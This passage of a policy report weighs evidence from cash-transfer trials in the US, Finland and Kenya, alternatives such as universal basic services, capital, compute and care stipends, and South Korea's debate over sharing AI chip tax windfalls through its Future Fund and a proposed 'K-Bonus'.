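Critics argue that the fall in work makes cash an expensive way to raise incomes. Each extra dollar left a household only 72 cents better off. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure and did not use it to find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour, and they found no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. The fall in work also grew for much of the study, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more.

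Supporters point out that the fall in hours was about 11 minutes a day. Recipients who cut back could have kept their hours and had more money, so they presumably valued the time more than the pay. Vivalt and colleagues urge policymakers to take that preference seriously. They also calculate that the government lost only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay little tax on extra earnings.

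Rhodes told Route Fifty (*Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*, 2024) that some recipients used the time to return to school, look for better-paid work or be with their children. On average, though, time spent on childcare did not change. The evidence of an effect on education is stronger for other members of the household. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that these members earned about $1,700 less a year but were more likely to be in education or training. Miller's *New Research* reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

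How much the fall in hours worked matters also depends on what AI does to jobs. If employers are short of staff, fewer hours mean less output, but if there are too few jobs, someone else may be glad to work those hours.

Both sides also cite other American pilots. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, draws on more than 40 of them to argue that cash strengthens employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. But only four of those had 500 or more recipients. Small pilots give erratic results, and some lose touch with many participants, so the OpenResearch estimate deserves more weight than that average.

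### Finland, Stockton and Kenya

Finland tested what happens when people can keep a benefit after finding a job. In 2017 and 2018, its benefits agency paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58. This was about what they already received, but they no longer had to look for work to get it. In the first year, they worked about as much as other unemployed people. In the year to October 2018, they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government had meanwhile tightened the rules on ordinary benefits, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the payment. Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of each group answered the survey.

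*Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) describes a trial in Stockton, California, that gave 131 people $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021 and gave nothing to a comparison group of 200. In the first year, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40%, while the share in the comparison group rose from 32% to 37%. The recipients' extra gain of 7 points amounts to about nine people and could easily be due to chance, though supporters often quote these figures. Recipients' mental health also improved in the first year, but that advantage faded during the pandemic.

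The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in 295 Kenyan villages. In 44 of them, every adult receives about $22 a month for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, those in 71 villages got about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. After roughly two years, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in total work, though people moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. Villagers promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. Many pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members took turns receiving a lump sum.

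The Kenyan result on work fits those from other poor countries. *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, a meta-analysis by Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2026), found that cash increased work and income on average. A likely reason is that many people there want to start a business but can't borrow the money. That is less of an obstacle in Texas, where it is easier to finance a small business or find a job.

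### What the trials cannot show

A payment for life could change decisions that a three-year payment doesn't. Few people would give up a career for money that stops in three years, so a permanent UBI could reduce work more than OpenResearch found. It could also encourage longer training, since students would know the money would last until they finished. The Kenyan trial suggests that people's decisions depend on how long they expect payments to last, but it took place in a very different economy.

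The American trials also paid too few people to affect prices or wages. A landlord in Dallas couldn't raise rents just because a handful of the city's tenants had an extra $1,000. If every tenant had it, landlords might try, and employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs. An earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya paid enough to test the effect on prices, which rose by only about 0.1% even though the transfers were worth about 15% of the local economy. But shops there had spare capacity, and prices might rise more in a rich country with a housing shortage. Effects on household spending also don't simply add up across a country. Ramey (2026) notes in *The Micro and Macro Effects of Government Household Transfers* that many researchers find temporary payments have strong effects on the spending of households that receive them, but that in advanced countries these effects don't appear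 in national totals.

Nobody in these trials paid higher taxes to fund the cash, so the OpenResearch trial did not test how such taxes would affect work. Under a national UBI, people who paid more in tax than they received might work more because they would be poorer, or less because they would keep less of each extra dollar they earned.

The trial also took place when jobs were not scarce and wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly. Most recipients used the money to top up their pay, but someone left without work by AI would have to live on it. The $12,000 a year would replace little more than half of the $22,000 that people in the comparison group earned on average.

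### Services, shares, computing power and paid care

OpenResearch acknowledges that $1,000 a month can't solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or high housing costs. Universal basic services would instead provide necessities such as housing, transport, health care and childcare for free. If the government built homes, it would add to the housing supply, whereas giving tenants cash helps them outbid each other for existing homes. In 2017, researchers at University College London proposed free food and housing for those most in need, and free local transport and internet access for everyone. They put the cost at about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of Britain's GDP.

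The main objection is that officials would choose what people get. A free bus pass is worth little in a village without buses, and a family that needs to repair its car can't use the pass to pay for the repair. OpenResearch recipients increased their spending in nearly every category, which suggests that their needs varied a lot.

Universal basic capital would give each person shares or other assets. Owners could collect dividends, vote at company meetings, leave the shares to their children and, if the rules allowed it, sell them. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, argue that this would avoid dividing society into givers and takers, because everyone would own part of the economy. They acknowledge that tax breaks for saving would not be enough, since half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, and they want governments to put money into people's investment accounts.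 But at a 4% annual payout, someone would need $300,000 in shares to receive $12,000 a year.

People who need money may also sell their shares early and cheaply. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold them for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but then someone facing eviction couldn't sell their shares to pay the rent.

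Universal basic compute is Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of AI computing capacity. People could use their share to have an AI model work for them, sell the share to a company or donate it to medical research. According to Knight, Altman said in May 2026 that fixed cash alone was not enough and suggested either universal basic compute or a public wealth fund instead.

Someone given computing power instead of cash would sell it if they needed to pay rent, and its price tends to fall as chips improve. If the price halved every year, a fixed amount of computing power worth $100 a month would be worth $12.50 a month after three years. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would hold its value better, provided capacity grew as fast as the price fell. Even then, the seller's income would depend on one market, where a few AI companies might be the main buyers.

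Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, proposed a "social investment stipend" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The government would pay a decent salary to people who spend their time on care, community service or education. A man could leave his job to look after his mother, or a former driver could train as a nurse, without losing all their income. Lee wanted to reward work that pays badly and that he thought people would still want other people to do. His proposal has some support from the OpenResearch trial, in which unconditional cash did not increase the time people spent caring for children.

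But Lee's conditions would be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to distinguish a daughter who cares for her father from one who just lives with him. Strict checks would require officials to enter people's homes. Without them, anyone who filled in the form could collect the stipend, which would make it in effect a UBI for those who applied.

### Would the payments last?

Any of these schemes could end if a later government lost interest in it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 series of essays. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. The argument goes like this:

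1. A government that depends on taxing workers collects more when they are healthy and well educated. That gives it a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Workers can also put pressure on it by striking.
2. A government that lives on oil needs wells, a port and guards. Its revenue hardly changes if most citizens are ill or can't read. Equatorial Guinea has earned billions from oil, yet much of its population has remained poor.
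3. If AI does most of the work, governments will get their money from AI companies and data centres. Educating citizens will no longer bring in much revenue.
4. Citizens will also lose the power to strike. If machines take over policing and warfare, rulers won't need to worry about soldiers refusing orders either.
5. A government could then cut the payments without losing revenue or facing much resistance.

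Not all oil states fit this pattern. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has used the money to support a generous welfare state. Saudi Arabia promised its citizens about $130 billion in extra spending during the Arab uprisings of 2011, although they could not vote the king out. But the king had reason to fear unrest, and AI surveillance could give governments less reason to fear it by making it easier to suppress. A lot therefore depends on whether elections and courts would still restrain governments that no longer needed workers.

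Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support people who do not work, and they explain how this support could continue. A rich person who stops paying taxes faces enforcement by a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and those taxpayers keep paying because they would face the same enforcement if they stopped. But Trammell and Ho understand why people want a stronger guarantee. By the same logic, robot owners could keep each other giving to charity forever, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

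They rank the main schemes by how much control citizens would have over capital, from least to most:

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since owners decide whether to give |
| UBI | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, plus shares that the state holds for them |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends even if the company moves abroad |
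| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Their own machines, which they can also shut down |

The kill switches would replace strikes by letting people stop machines as workers now stop work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could endanger critical infrastructure. They also note that the ranking is not strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would.

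More control over capital would not necessarily make people's income safer. Shareholders rely on courts to protect their property, and a government strong enough to stop a UBI might also be able to seize shares. In less extreme cases, shares would still help protect people's income. Politicians can cut a payment in a single budget, as Alaska's governor did when he halved the state's dividend in 2016, but taking shares from millions of owners would probably provoke more resistance.

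A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons this might not spread ownership enough, including that people may save too little. The OpenResearch recipients' net worth barely changed, though people who expected to lose their wages for good might save more.

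## South Korea's dispute over an AI dividend

Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since June 2025, began giving young people money without a means test in 2016, when he was a city mayor. The AI boom has since brought the national government far more revenue than it expected, and Lee's party and its opponents disagree about whether to give citizens some of it in cash.

### Lee's payments to 24-year-olds

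Lee introduced a "youth dividend" in Seongnam, a city of about a million people near Seoul. Every 24-year-old who had lived there for at least three years could claim it, whatever their income. The city planned to pay 250,000 won a quarter but started with half that, because it feared the national government would cut its funding in response. The city paid in vouchers that only local businesses accepted, and some recipients resold theirs online at a discount.

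As governor of the surrounding province, Gyeonggi, Lee extended the idea in 2019 as a "youth basic income". The province paid 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter for up to a year, for a maximum of 1 million won (about $860 at the time). They had to have lived in Gyeonggi for the past three years, or for ten years overall. The money came as local currency, which people could spend at small businesses in their own city or county but not at large supermarkets or department stores.

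The province's research institute reported that about 80% of the recipients it surveyed in 2019 were satisfied. It later compared recipients with 24-year-olds in other provinces and reported modest gains in happiness. But the province did not choose recipients by lottery, so differences between Gyeonggi and the rest of the country could have affected the comparison, as could the pandemic, which began within a year of the first payments. The programme also provides little evidence of how a UBI would affect work, since 1 million won was only about three weeks' full-time pay at the minimum wage.

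Lee said local currency would also help small shops. In 2020, the Korea Institute of Public Finance, a state research body, countered that it mostly moves sales from one business to another. If someone buys groceries from a corner shop instead of a supermarket in the next city, the corner shop gains what the supermarket loses. When every city adopts the same rule, these gains largely cancel out. Gyeonggi's institute replied that sales had risen at shops that took the currency, which could be true even if total national spending had not changed.

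### The "basic society" and a Korean Nvidia

In his 2022 presidential campaign, Lee promised every citizen 250,000 won a year, rising later to 1 million won. The higher payment would have cost about 52 trillion won a year. He lost narrowly, and by 2025 he was talking about a "basic society", in which the state would guarantee a decent life by giving cash to some groups and providing public services such as housing, health and care. He argued that the country needed this because new technology would require fewer workers and concentrate wealth.

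In March 2025, Lee suggested that if a company like Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, emerged in South Korea, private investors could own 70% of it and citizens 30%, so people might depend less on taxes. Conservatives called the idea socialist and asked who would start a company on those terms. Supporters answered that the state could buy its stake by investing early, as Taiwan's government did when it provided almost half of the initial capital for the chipmaker TSMC.

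Even a success on that scale would have given people little cash. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion at the time, so a 30% stake would have been worth about $17,000 per South Korean. But Nvidia had paid only $834 million in dividends in its latest financial year, and 30% of that is about $5 per person. To pay people more, the state would have had to sell shares.

In May 2025, shortly before he won the presidency, Lee pledged a committee to plan the basic society, a child allowance that would gradually cover everyone under 18, and a basic income for rural areas. His pledges did not include a nationwide UBI.

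The rural programme began with the 2026 budget and pays every resident of selected counties 150,000 won a month in local currency. The government's draft 2027 budget would extend it from 17 counties to 35, Lim Yong-woo and Lee Kang reported in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (2026). The draft set aside 1.17 trillion won to cover half the cost, with local governments paying the rest. The combined funding would cover about 1.3 million people, or 2.5% of the population.

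### Where the chip money went

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the advanced memory chips that AI data centres need, and shortages have pushed up prices and profits. The top rate of corporation tax is 25%, so another 100 trillion won in profit can bring the government up to 25 trillion won. The Bank of Korea expects the boom to add 576 trillion won to the economy in 2026, according to Kim Kyung-min's *"반도체로 번 돈, 국민배당"…김민석, 'K-보너스' 제안* (2026). Companies would get 328 trillion won of this, the government 177 trillion and households 41 trillion, or 7%.

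Many households have become poorer during the boom. In the third quarter of 2026, household income rose 0.8% from a year earlier but fell 2.1% after inflation, Kim Bo-kyoung reported in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (2026).

On 12 May, Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed that the country return part of AI's "excess profits" to all citizens as a "national dividend". He argued that the profits rest on an industrial base that the whole population built over half a century, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026). This argument suits a national dividend better than the one about AI training data does, because Koreans paid for most of the schools and roads their chipmakers rely on. Kim Yong-beom left open whether people would get cash, larger pensions or money for training, and he conceded that without excess tax revenue the dividend would be "a hollow idea".

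Lee appeared to reject the proposal on 8 June, when he told a press conference that the government would focus on long-term investment, including in areas that private companies could not handle. Moon's Herald editorial, *Surplus tax revenue should seed Korea's next growth engines* (2026), concluded that he had settled the debate. Two days later, *The Economist* published an interview in which Lee said that returning part of the excess profits to the public would require a new mechanism like basic income. The two statements are compatible because, according to Han Jae-jun's *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"* (2026), Lee thought it was too early to share out AI wealth but wanted the country to consider it for the long term.

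In July, Lee announced a "future response fund" for new industries, young people, regional development and education (The Korea Times, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*, 2026). Officials now call it the Future Fund. According to Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, the government plans to calculate a benchmark, which is the tax it would collect if revenue had kept growing at its average rate over the past ten years, and put any forecast revenue above it into the fund. If the benchmark is 400 trillion won and the forecast is 500 trillion, the fund gets 100 trillion. If revenue later falls to 380 trillion against a benchmark of 420 trillion, the government can withdraw 40 trillion to fill the gap.

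Most of this money is revenue above its ten-year trend, rather than excess tax revenue, which strictly means receipts above the government's forecast. Revenue can far exceed the trend and still match the forecast. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reported on 3 December that the fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, including 158.5 trillion from revenue above the trend and 39.2 trillion from excess tax revenue.

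Schools and local governments used to receive about 40% of domestic tax revenue automatically. Under those rules, they would have received about 63 trillion of the 158.5 trillion won. Now the fund gets its share first, and new formulas determine the grants to schools and local governments. Regional education chiefs objected, but the budget minister promised not to cut school budgets.

### How much of the fund is cash

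The National Assembly passed the law creating the fund on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions (Edaily, *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인*, 2026). The conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, had wanted the money to go towards government debt. In return for a budget deal, it won a cut from 30% to 20% in the share of the fund's spending that ministers can rearrange without parliament, and a legal basis for using surplus money to repay bonds (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

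The fund will spend 39 trillion won on its programmes in 2027 and keep 129 trillion won in reserve, Lim Yong-woo reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (2026). The September draft had planned 45.4 trillion won of programmes, including 7 trillion won (15.5%) for seven kinds of cash or direct support:

| Programme | Trillion won in the September draft |
|---|---|
| Child allowance, 200,000–300,000 won a month | 2.93 |
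| Government top-ups to young people's savings | 1.70 |
| Rural basic income | 1.17 |
| Grants for new parents | 0.70 |
| Rent support for young people | 0.23 |
| Marriage grants | 0.17 |
| Investment accounts for children | 0.15 |

The December deal moved the child allowance and the birth and marriage grants to the ordinary budget or other funds. If the other four programmes stayed in the fund at their September amounts, they would cost 3.2 trillion won, or about 8% of the fund's programme spending. Only the rural basic income pays everyone in an area regardless of age or income.

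### The K-Bonus

Kim Min-seok, the leader of Lee's Democratic Party, revived the idea of a national dividend on 30 November. He wrote on X that the country should consider paying out excess tax revenue as a "K-Bonus" when real incomes are falling and consumers are spending little. He didn't say how much it would be, who would get it or when.

Some analysts suggested using the 20% of programme spending that ministers can rearrange, which is about 7.8 trillion won, or 150,000 won per person. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told Kim Bo-kyoung that this would not work, because the rule covers only existing programmes. Even if the government moved money from the fund's reserves to its general account, parliament would still have to approve a new payment, probably through a supplementary budget. Lee's government set a precedent for that in 2025, when it gave everyone at least 150,000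 won in spending coupons.

A one-off bonus is far from a basic income. These two illustrations assume a population of 51.7 million:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration 1: a monthly UBI | 300,000 won × 12 months × 51.7 million people | about 186 trillion won a year |
| Illustration 2: a yearly dividend from investment returns | 5% of 200 trillion won ÷ 51.7 million people | about 193,000 won each a year |

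The UBI would use up the whole Future Fund in about 13 months. The dividend could continue indefinitely if the fund kept earning 5% after inflation, but it would come to only about 16,000 won a month. Paying 300,000 won a month from a 5% return would take a fund of about 3,700 trillion won, which is larger than Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The dividend estimate is also generous, because the government plans to spend part of the money immediately. A 5% return on the 129 trillion won in reserve would pay each person about 125,000 won a year, or about 10,400 won a month.

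### Votes, prices and debt

The People Power Party calls the K-Bonus a handout meant to win the next general election. Its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, said that people need jobs, not dividends. Kim Min-seok denied that he was buying votes and said he had not settled on any one method (Lee Ha-young, *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박 "국민 기여 있다"*, 2026). He argued that the public, through the state, had helped produce the excess revenue. This is a reason to share the money, but it doesn't answer the charge about elections. A law that paid out a fixed share of the revenue every year would answer it better, because politicians would have less control over the timing.

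Critics also warn about inflation. Park Choong-kwon, a spokesman for the People Power Party, pointed out that the central bank had raised interest rates three times since July, to 3.25%, while the ruling party wanted to put more money into the economy. Supporters of the bonus can reply that retail sales fell by 4.2% in October, the steepest monthly drop since July 2020. At 7.8 trillion won, the bonus would be about 0.3% of GDP, so its effect on prices would probably be small. A UBI of 300,000 won a month would be more than 20 times as large, so the inflation argument against it would be much stronger.

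Park also described the bonus as "a bill sent to future generations". The government has run deficits averaging about 100 trillion won a year, so it could use any money it pays out to borrow less instead. If it pays 3.5% interest, using 7.8 trillion won to reduce the debt would save about 5,300 won per person each year. A family short of money might reasonably prefer 150,000 won now. The December deal also uses the fund to cut bond sales in 2027 by 17.5 trillion won, according to Ra Chang-hyun's *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'* (2026), so some of the chip money is already going towards limiting the debt.

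### Temporary money and permanent promises

The boom may end long before people stop needing the payments. The National Assembly's budget office expects revenue to be above its long-term trend in 2027 and 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030. In 2023, South Korea's tax revenue was 56.4 trillion won below forecast, partly because chipmakers' profits had collapsed.

The economist Kim Jeong-sik told Lim and Lee Kang that the government should allow for a fall in revenue when planning its spending, and that cash support leaves less money for new technology. Kim Woo-cheol, a professor of taxation, said the rural basic income was an ordinary income subsidy and had little to do with preparing for the future. He would rather the government spend the money for young people's savings on training them for the AI era.

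Some members of Lee's party shared the concern about permanent promises. Lee Yeon-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, said that the child allowance would last at least 50 years but the fund was temporary, as Cho Jung-hoon reported in *여·야, 미래기금 '평행선'⋯여당서도 아동수당 편입에 '갸우뚱'* (2026). Parliament then moved the allowance out of the fund. But it also used the fund's reserves to pay for 4.1 trillion won of extra spending in the 2027 budget, including childcare subsidies that will need money every year.

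Kim Yong-beom replies that this boom differs from earlier ones. Companies first bought memory to train AI models, and now they also need it to run those models and to build AI agents and robots. He expects the combined demand to keep profits high for years. If he is wrong, the 129 trillion won in reserve could pay for programmes at their 2027 level for just over three years, or less if it also had to cover a fall in ordinary tax revenue. A one-off K-Bonus would avoid this problem because it would not commit the government to later payments, but it would give people no lasting security.

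Yoo Jong-sung, who heads an inequality research centre at Yonsei University, wants a permanent payment with permanent funding. In *국가 차원 'AI 기본사회' 비전·실행계획 세우자* (2026), he argues that early industrialisation needed many workers but AI replaces workers, so the government should plan from the start how to share the gains. He calls for major tax reform, a nationwide basic income and "basic capital", a sum of wealth for each person. The French economist Thomas Piketty told him that a wealth tax on the richest should pay for basic capital, but that South Korea needed basic income first because so many people there, especially the elderly, are poor.

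Tax reform would address the objection that the money is temporary, but it would be expensive. The UBI in the first illustration would cost as much as 23% of the government's 2027 budget. Yoo wants experiments and public debate before the country decides. He complains that Lee's Basic Society Committee started work only in April 2026, and that by September it had published no draft plan and had not said how to use the Future Fund.

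### Norway or Mongolia

Moon's editorial contrasts Norway, which saved its oil money, with Mongolia, which promised its citizens cash after the discovery of the huge Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold deposit. When mineral prices fell, Mongolia came close to default.

The warning about Mongolia is fair, but the payments were only part of the country's problem. In 2011, the government paid every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month (about $17), partly by borrowing against mining income it had not yet received. It ended the universal payments in 2012 and needed an international rescue in 2017. By then, it had also borrowed heavily for other purposes, including $1.5 billion from a single bond issue in 2012. A K-Bonus paid from taxes already collected would be less risky, but a permanent payment that relied on future chip profits would repeat Mongolia's mistake.

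The Future Fund doesn't closely follow Norway's example either. Norway invests its oil money abroad and spends only a small part of the fund each year, while South Korea plans to spend 39 trillion won of its fund in the first year, much of it on industries at home. Those investments could pay off, but a chip slump that cut the government's tax revenue would also reduce the value of some of them.
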